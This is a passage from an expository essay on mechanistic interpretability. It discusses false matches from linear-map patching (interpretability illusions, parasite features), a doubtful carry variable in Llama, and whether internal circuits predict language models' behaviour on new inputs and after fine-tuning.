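Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so their behavior might have fewer competing explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who expects large models not to have multiple explanations has to show why.

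### How linear maps can mislead

Restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem the theorem raises. A linear map can't store a separate answer for every patching test, but it can still produce false matches. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and others described what they called an interpretability illusion, which involves two directions in activation space. Inputs differ along the first direction, but later layers don't use it. The second is dormant: activations don't vary along it between ordinary inputs, but the output would change if they did. Patching along a line between the two moves the activations along both, so a difference that normally has no effect on the network's answer changes it.

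Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that a real representation can also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions doesn't make a finding false. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group also argued that such findings still help people predict and control the model. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a wider class of false matches, which don't need a dormant direction. They first imagine adding one neuron to a language model that handles English grammar correctly. The neuron's value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. No weights lead out of this neuron, so the model's outputs stay exactly the same.

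Suppose the inert neuron's value is g and another number in the same layer, n, controls the verb. The model assigns "is" a higher probability than "are" when n is below 0, and a lower one when n is above 0. A linear map can replace these two numbers with u = n + 3g and v = n − 3g. In the last row of this table, we patch u from the second sentence into the first and then solve for g and n again.

| Sentence | g | n | u | v | Verb |
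|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −1 | −4 | 2 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −1 | 2 | −4 | is |
| The first sentence with u from the second | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | are |

The patch seems to show that a feminine subject causes a plural verb, although the model never uses g. This result depends on the 3 in the formulas. With u = n + g and v = n − g, the patch would move n only to 0, which is not enough to change the verb. A rotation cannot stretch one axis in this way, so it produces false matches less easily than a general linear map does.

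The definitions in *Parasite Features* generalize this example. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some property from inputs that don't. A steering direction pushes the output one way or the other when the activations move far enough along it. A parasite feature combines the two, making the network appear to implement an algorithm that links the property to the output, even though the two directions are causally independent.

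Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can always make such a combination pass the patching tests if both directions exist and the inputs in each class are close enough together along the discriminative direction. If the inputs in a class are too spread out, patching between two of them can also change the output. Under stricter assumptions, they prove the same result for rotations.

They don't fully define causal independence, but they think the two directions are generally independent if they concern unrelated properties, such as gender and number, or if they don't interact in the network's computation. Someone who calls a feature parasitic therefore needs evidence of causal independence in addition to the patching results.

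### A doubtful carry in Llama

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then looked for parasite features in real models. Their maps rotated a whole layer and applied a general linear map to only two of the rotated coordinates, so they were only slightly more flexible than rotations. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, they found a feature through which the subject's gender strongly affected whether the verb was singular or plural. The effect was weaker when they used rotations alone. An ordinary run shows that this feature is false, because the model doesn't normally use plural verbs for women.

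The other case is more worrying because researchers might have believed it. A published benchmark for interpretability methods included the hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by computing the two digits and a carry. In 27 + 64 = 91, the last digits add to 11, so there is a carry, but in 18 + 11 = 29 there is none. If the model has a variable for the carry, patching it from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations had yielded no such variable, but the slightly more flexible maps yielded one that worked well in patching tests. Ordinary runs could not rule it out, because Llama gets over 99% of these sums right.

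To check it, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the activations to points all over the two-dimensional space that the map had found. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but Llama's answer changed only when the activations moved along the other, perpendicular diagonal. When they did the same for normal subject-verb agreement, a single direction could both separate the sentences and change the verb.

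They also removed the two-dimensional space from the activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random spaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%. Llama's addition therefore seems to depend little on this space, although other parts of the model may have compensated. In another test, they could also use the difference between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do.

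These results show that a researcher who relied on patching scores could have reported a carrying algorithm based on a variable that the model hardly uses. They don't prove that Llama adds without carrying, since it might encode a carry non-linearly.

### Should researchers allow only linear maps?

One response to the theorem is to keep the restriction to linear maps despite these problems. A linear map is too simple to contain the whole algorithm, and the next layer of the network can use linearly encoded information directly. Of the maps tested in the Pythia experiments, the linear map's success also most closely followed the model's own.

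The restriction to linear maps relies on the assumption that networks encode information linearly, and Csordás and others have found small networks that don't. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss variables that are encoded nonlinearly. They also can't use the matches they find as evidence that representations are linear, because they assumed this from the start. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps only when there is independent reason to expect the relevant features to be encoded linearly.

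If the restriction on maps is justified, it helps the view that the tensor operations implement a particular algorithm, because many candidate algorithms then fail to fit. It also helps the view that models use many local rules. Without some restriction, a compact algorithm would fit even a network that got every sum right by combining the outputs of thousands of rules, and nobody could distinguish that network from one that used the compact algorithm.

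### Can implementation be cheap?

Another response is to accept the theorem, expect less from claims about implementation, and demand more of explanations. Above all, explanations would have to succeed in new cases, as Geiger and colleagues want. The maps found for random language models would do badly by that standard, since Sutter, Minder and colleagues report that such maps can fail on sentences with unfamiliar names. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar, pragmatic position, in which several explanations can be acceptable if they help people predict or control the network.

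This response suits the view that both descriptions are algorithms, because that view allows more than one correct higher-level description. It is less helpful to people who believe that the tensor operations implement one algorithm, which researchers can discover. If the requirements for implementing an algorithm are easy to meet, "this network implements column addition" means little more than "this network adds correctly". Those who hold that the tensor operations are the algorithm can also point out that only their description doesn't depend on a choice of map.

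### Are simpler maps better?

Researchers could penalize complicated maps rather than ban them. An eight-layer map takes far longer to describe than an algorithm with one internal variable, so a match that needs such a map would score poorly. This response fits the view that circuits are real patterns, since the length of the description would then include the translation, much as Millhouse proposed. It also gives a reason to take the training results seriously, because a match required simpler maps as the model learned the task.

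It is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. Researchers faced the same question when they trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. Some researchers checked how much a probe could memorize, others measured the tradeoff between complexity and accuracy, and others looked for the probe that gave the shortest total description. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, researchers never settled the question.

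Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't rule out some of the false matches. The map used to find a carry in Llama was barely more complicated than a rotation. In the tiny networks, Méloux and colleagues could not narrow the explanations to one by choosing the simplest, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Several kinds of evidence

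The remaining response is to stop relying on a single score. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare interpretability with neuroscience, where researchers have long faced similar problems. They distinguish showing that a component affects behaviour from showing what the component does. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers it. The immediate effect came partly from disturbing other regions, so it was poor evidence of what the silenced region does. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later parts of the model may partly compensate.

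Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state exactly what operation they think a component performs, then predict which other quantities should and should not change after an intervention. In the Llama tests, for example, a carry should change the answer by exactly ten, and removing it should damage addition. The proposed variable passed the patching test but did badly on both of these tests.

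Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring researchers to give a causal reason for leaving any part of the network out of an explanation. This would count against circuits that reach the right answers only because the search left out the rest of the network.

The most promising way to defend the view that a network implements one particular algorithm is to require several kinds of evidence, because this can rule out rival algorithms without assuming that representations are linear. Hu and colleagues also cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same during training and across models of different sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. We would expect this if the algorithm were a real feature of the networks and the components only its implementation.

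Even so, no amount of testing is guaranteed to single out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms describe the world differently but predict the same results in every experiment. If two algorithms agreed with a network on every possible test, there might be no fact about which one it uses. Dennett took this view of the machine that two people interpret as different Turing machines.

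## Which description predicts new behaviour

Two algorithms that fit every test researchers have run may still give different outputs on inputs nobody has tried. Geiger and colleagues therefore judge an algorithmic explanation largely by how well it predicts a system's behaviour in new circumstances. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists prediction among the aims of interpretability research, along with evaluating and controlling models.

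### Why a correct mapping is not enough

If we want to explain only a fixed set of answers from one network at one time, Geiger and colleagues find it hard to imagine what an explanation would need beyond satisfying their definition of implementation. Even if the translation is very strange, we still learn how to control the network and what would happen if we changed the algorithm's variables.

People usually also care about new inputs, the effects of further training, and tasks such as summarizing a text, which have no complete list of cases or even a precise definition. A high score on a benchmark doesn't show that a model can do such a task in general.

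Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who moves from matching faces to matching arrows. Predicting whether she will succeed depends on whether she can treat "up" and "down" as new inputs to the test she used for faces. If she fails, the brain state that seemed to represent "these two match" represented matching only for a limited range of things.

A translation built around the old inputs gives no reason to expect that it will also describe how the system treats new ones. Variables that are natural to the system are a better guide, and Geiger and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason to focus on linear maps. Predicting the effects of further training also requires knowing how the system learns.

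### Running a network and understanding it

People who hold that the tensor operations are the algorithm can reply that their description already predicts everything the network does. Anyone with the weights can run the network on a new input to get its output, or train a copy to find out what further training would do. If accuracy on a given input were the only standard, no circuit could predict the output better than running the full network.

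But each run gives one answer, and only for an input that someone has thought of. The hand-built network for comparing pairs shows what a shorter description can add. If p and q are the gaps within the two pairs, the network outputs "different relations" when |p − q| is greater than 0.99(p + q). When both pairs are mismatched and q is the larger gap, this is a mistake, and it happens when

q / p > (1 + 0.99) / (1 − 0.99) = 199.

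The equality tests therefore predict the network's answer for all numbers, unless both pairs are mismatched and one gap is more than 199 times the other. No series of runs could establish this, because it covers infinitely many inputs. We can also predict the effect of an edit. If we replace −0.99 with −0.5 in the last matrix, the limit falls from 199 to 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. The edited network will give the wrong answer for (0,1,0,4), which the original gets right.

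We derived the limit from the weights, so a defender of the tensor view can correctly say that, for a network with 36 weights, the prediction comes from the tensor description and some algebra. In a language model, nobody could do the algebra without first finding simpler parts to reason about. Compact proofs depend on an explanation of the network for the same reason.

### Predicting whether a model is right

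Running a model shows what it answers but not whether the answer is correct. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a model's internal variables can help predict this correctness. They gave Llama 3 8B five tasks: the indirect-object task, judging whether an item costs between two given amounts (PriceTag), recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) and following an instruction (UnlearnHP). For each task, they prepared two kinds of unfamiliar prompt on which the model made more mistakes, such as PriceTag prompts with prices in lira instead of dollars.

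Huang and colleagues' best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that researchers have already found on familiar prompts. In the indirect-object task, the algorithm's variable records whether the right name came first or second. When the model answers an unfamiliar prompt, they copy the activations for this variable into runs on several familiar prompts. If those runs give the answers that the algorithm predicts, the model probably computed the variable correctly, and its answer to the new prompt is more likely to be right.

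They compared this method with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens, and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. These probes used activations chosen without regard to their role in the task. The scores below give the probability that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

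| Task | Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Best baseline | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object | Names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL | Different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU | Distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP | Rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

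Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was less consistent on familiar prompts. On ordinary PriceTag prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.907 and a probe on the last token scored 0.955, but the probe fell to 0.627 when the currency changed.

To make a prediction, the method needs the model's answer to the new prompt and then several more runs, so it takes more compute than getting the answer alone. Another method, which checks how clearly the activations fit one of the variable's known values, takes less compute but usually did worse. The algorithm for MMLU covers only the multiple-choice format, not how the model works out an answer about law or algebra.

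The researchers tested more directly whether the algorithm's variables matter by training the same kind of probe on them and on the remaining activations. The variables gave better predictions in seven of the ten unfamiliar settings. They did clearly worse on rephrased indirect-object sentences (0.665 against 0.749) and very slightly worse in the other two settings. Activations that the model uses for a task therefore usually give better predictions than other activations, but the patching test also contributes to the success of counterfactual simulation.

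### Circuits on other versions of a task

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter, and found circuits for them in three language models. They then compared 136 pairs of versions. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version; in 86, only one did; and in 7, neither did. They counted a circuit as failing on the other version if it was less faithful there than that version's own circuit by more than chance would explain, so some failures may be small.

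Other drops in faithfulness were large. One task lists objects and boxes ("The key is in box D, the rose is in box C") and asks what one of the boxes contains. In the model Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Most people would call this one task, and a researcher who had tested only the first position might have claimed to know how the model does it. By contrast, circuits for continuing a repeated sequence worked on the other version of the task in every comparison.

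A circuit can have a high faithfulness score on the original prompts and still fail in these ways. When Rai and colleagues mixed additions with questions about boxes, they got a single circuit for Llama 3.1 8B with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the model used different mechanisms for the two tasks. Nearly all the mixed circuit's connections came from the circuits for the separate tasks, but someone who looked only at its scores could have concluded that the model used one mechanism for both.

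*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports a more positive result for questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. Removing a circuit found on one set of questions also reduced accuracy on three other datasets, by more than removing a random circuit did. The same parts of the model therefore matter for new questions, but this doesn't show that anyone could use the circuit to predict the model's answers.

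### Further training and edits

Fine-tuning is further training on a particular kind of task. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared circuits before and after fine-tuning on five kinds of mathematical problem that the models initially did badly. The circuits kept most of their components, but the connections changed two to three times as much as the components did. Earlier studies, mostly of tasks that models could already do, had found that fine-tuning mainly added components to existing circuits. A circuit found before fine-tuning may therefore show roughly which components a model will use later, but it is less reliable for predicting how they will interact, which an account of an algorithm has to describe.

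The researchers then used circuits to guide fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds a small number of new weights to each layer and leaves the old ones unchanged. When they gave more new weights to the five layers whose connections changed most, accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random. But they could identify the right layers only by comparing the circuit with one from a model they had already fine-tuned, so they had not predicted which layers would change most.

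Another of their experiments came closer to one. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, they chose the layers using circuits for the separate steps. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 67.2% when they used circuits for the two-step problems themselves and 62.3% with random layers. The circuits for the separate steps therefore helped a little with the combined task.

Finding where a model stores something also doesn't guarantee that researchers can edit it there. In a 2023 paper that Wang and colleagues cite, Peter Hase and others reported "surprising differences" between locating knowledge in language models by causal tests and editing it.

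### Predicting a rule from parts that work against it

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used models' activations on familiar inputs to predict how the models would treat new ones. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted all the training examples. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while the other also requires correct nesting and so rejects "())(". The models all classified familiar strings almost perfectly, but they differed on strings where the rules disagree.

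In some models, attention heads picked out the places in a familiar string where more parentheses had closed than opened. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. Li and colleagues then ablated attention by making all heads attend equally to every earlier token. Models with one type of head followed the rule less often after this change, while models with another type followed it more often. The second type of head had therefore worked against the rule, even though its presence helped predict that a model would follow it.

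Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics studies linking red hair to painkiller tolerance. Such a link can help with prediction even if hair colour has no effect on how painkillers work. Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, meaning that a theory has to predict well but need not describe the real mechanism. However, they needed hundreds of similar models to learn which patterns go with which rule, and nobody is likely to train hundreds of large language models for this purpose.

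Their results also show that causal tests on familiar inputs can mislead. The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Some one-layer models accepted any new string that began with an opening parenthesis. They did not follow this rule on familiar strings, so researchers who studied only those could easily have missed it. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it on familiar strings.

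### Does good prediction show that the model runs the algorithm?

If we predict that a model will follow the nesting rule, we are predicting which strings it will accept, not the steps by which it decides. In Marr's terms, this prediction supports a claim at the computational level. A prediction can support a claim about the steps only if rival procedures would lead us to expect something different. For example, only the pizza method should give weak scores for certain pairs of numbers.

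A description that fails to predict new behaviour may still be correct for some cases. Qwen's circuit for the first object in a list does not explain the model's answers about the eighth, but it may correctly describe how the model answers questions about the first. The failure counts against the claim that the model uses this circuit for the whole task.

Mistakes that researchers predict in advance are especially good evidence, because far fewer algorithms give a particular wrong answer than give the right one. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 example in which Wes Gurnee and others inspected a model's attention patterns during a counting task and used them to construct a "visual illusion" that would make it fail. Nikankin and colleagues' analysis of wrong sums gave weaker evidence, because they looked for the cause after the model had made the mistakes. Predicting mistakes is still hard, and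 *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting failures to generalize a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.
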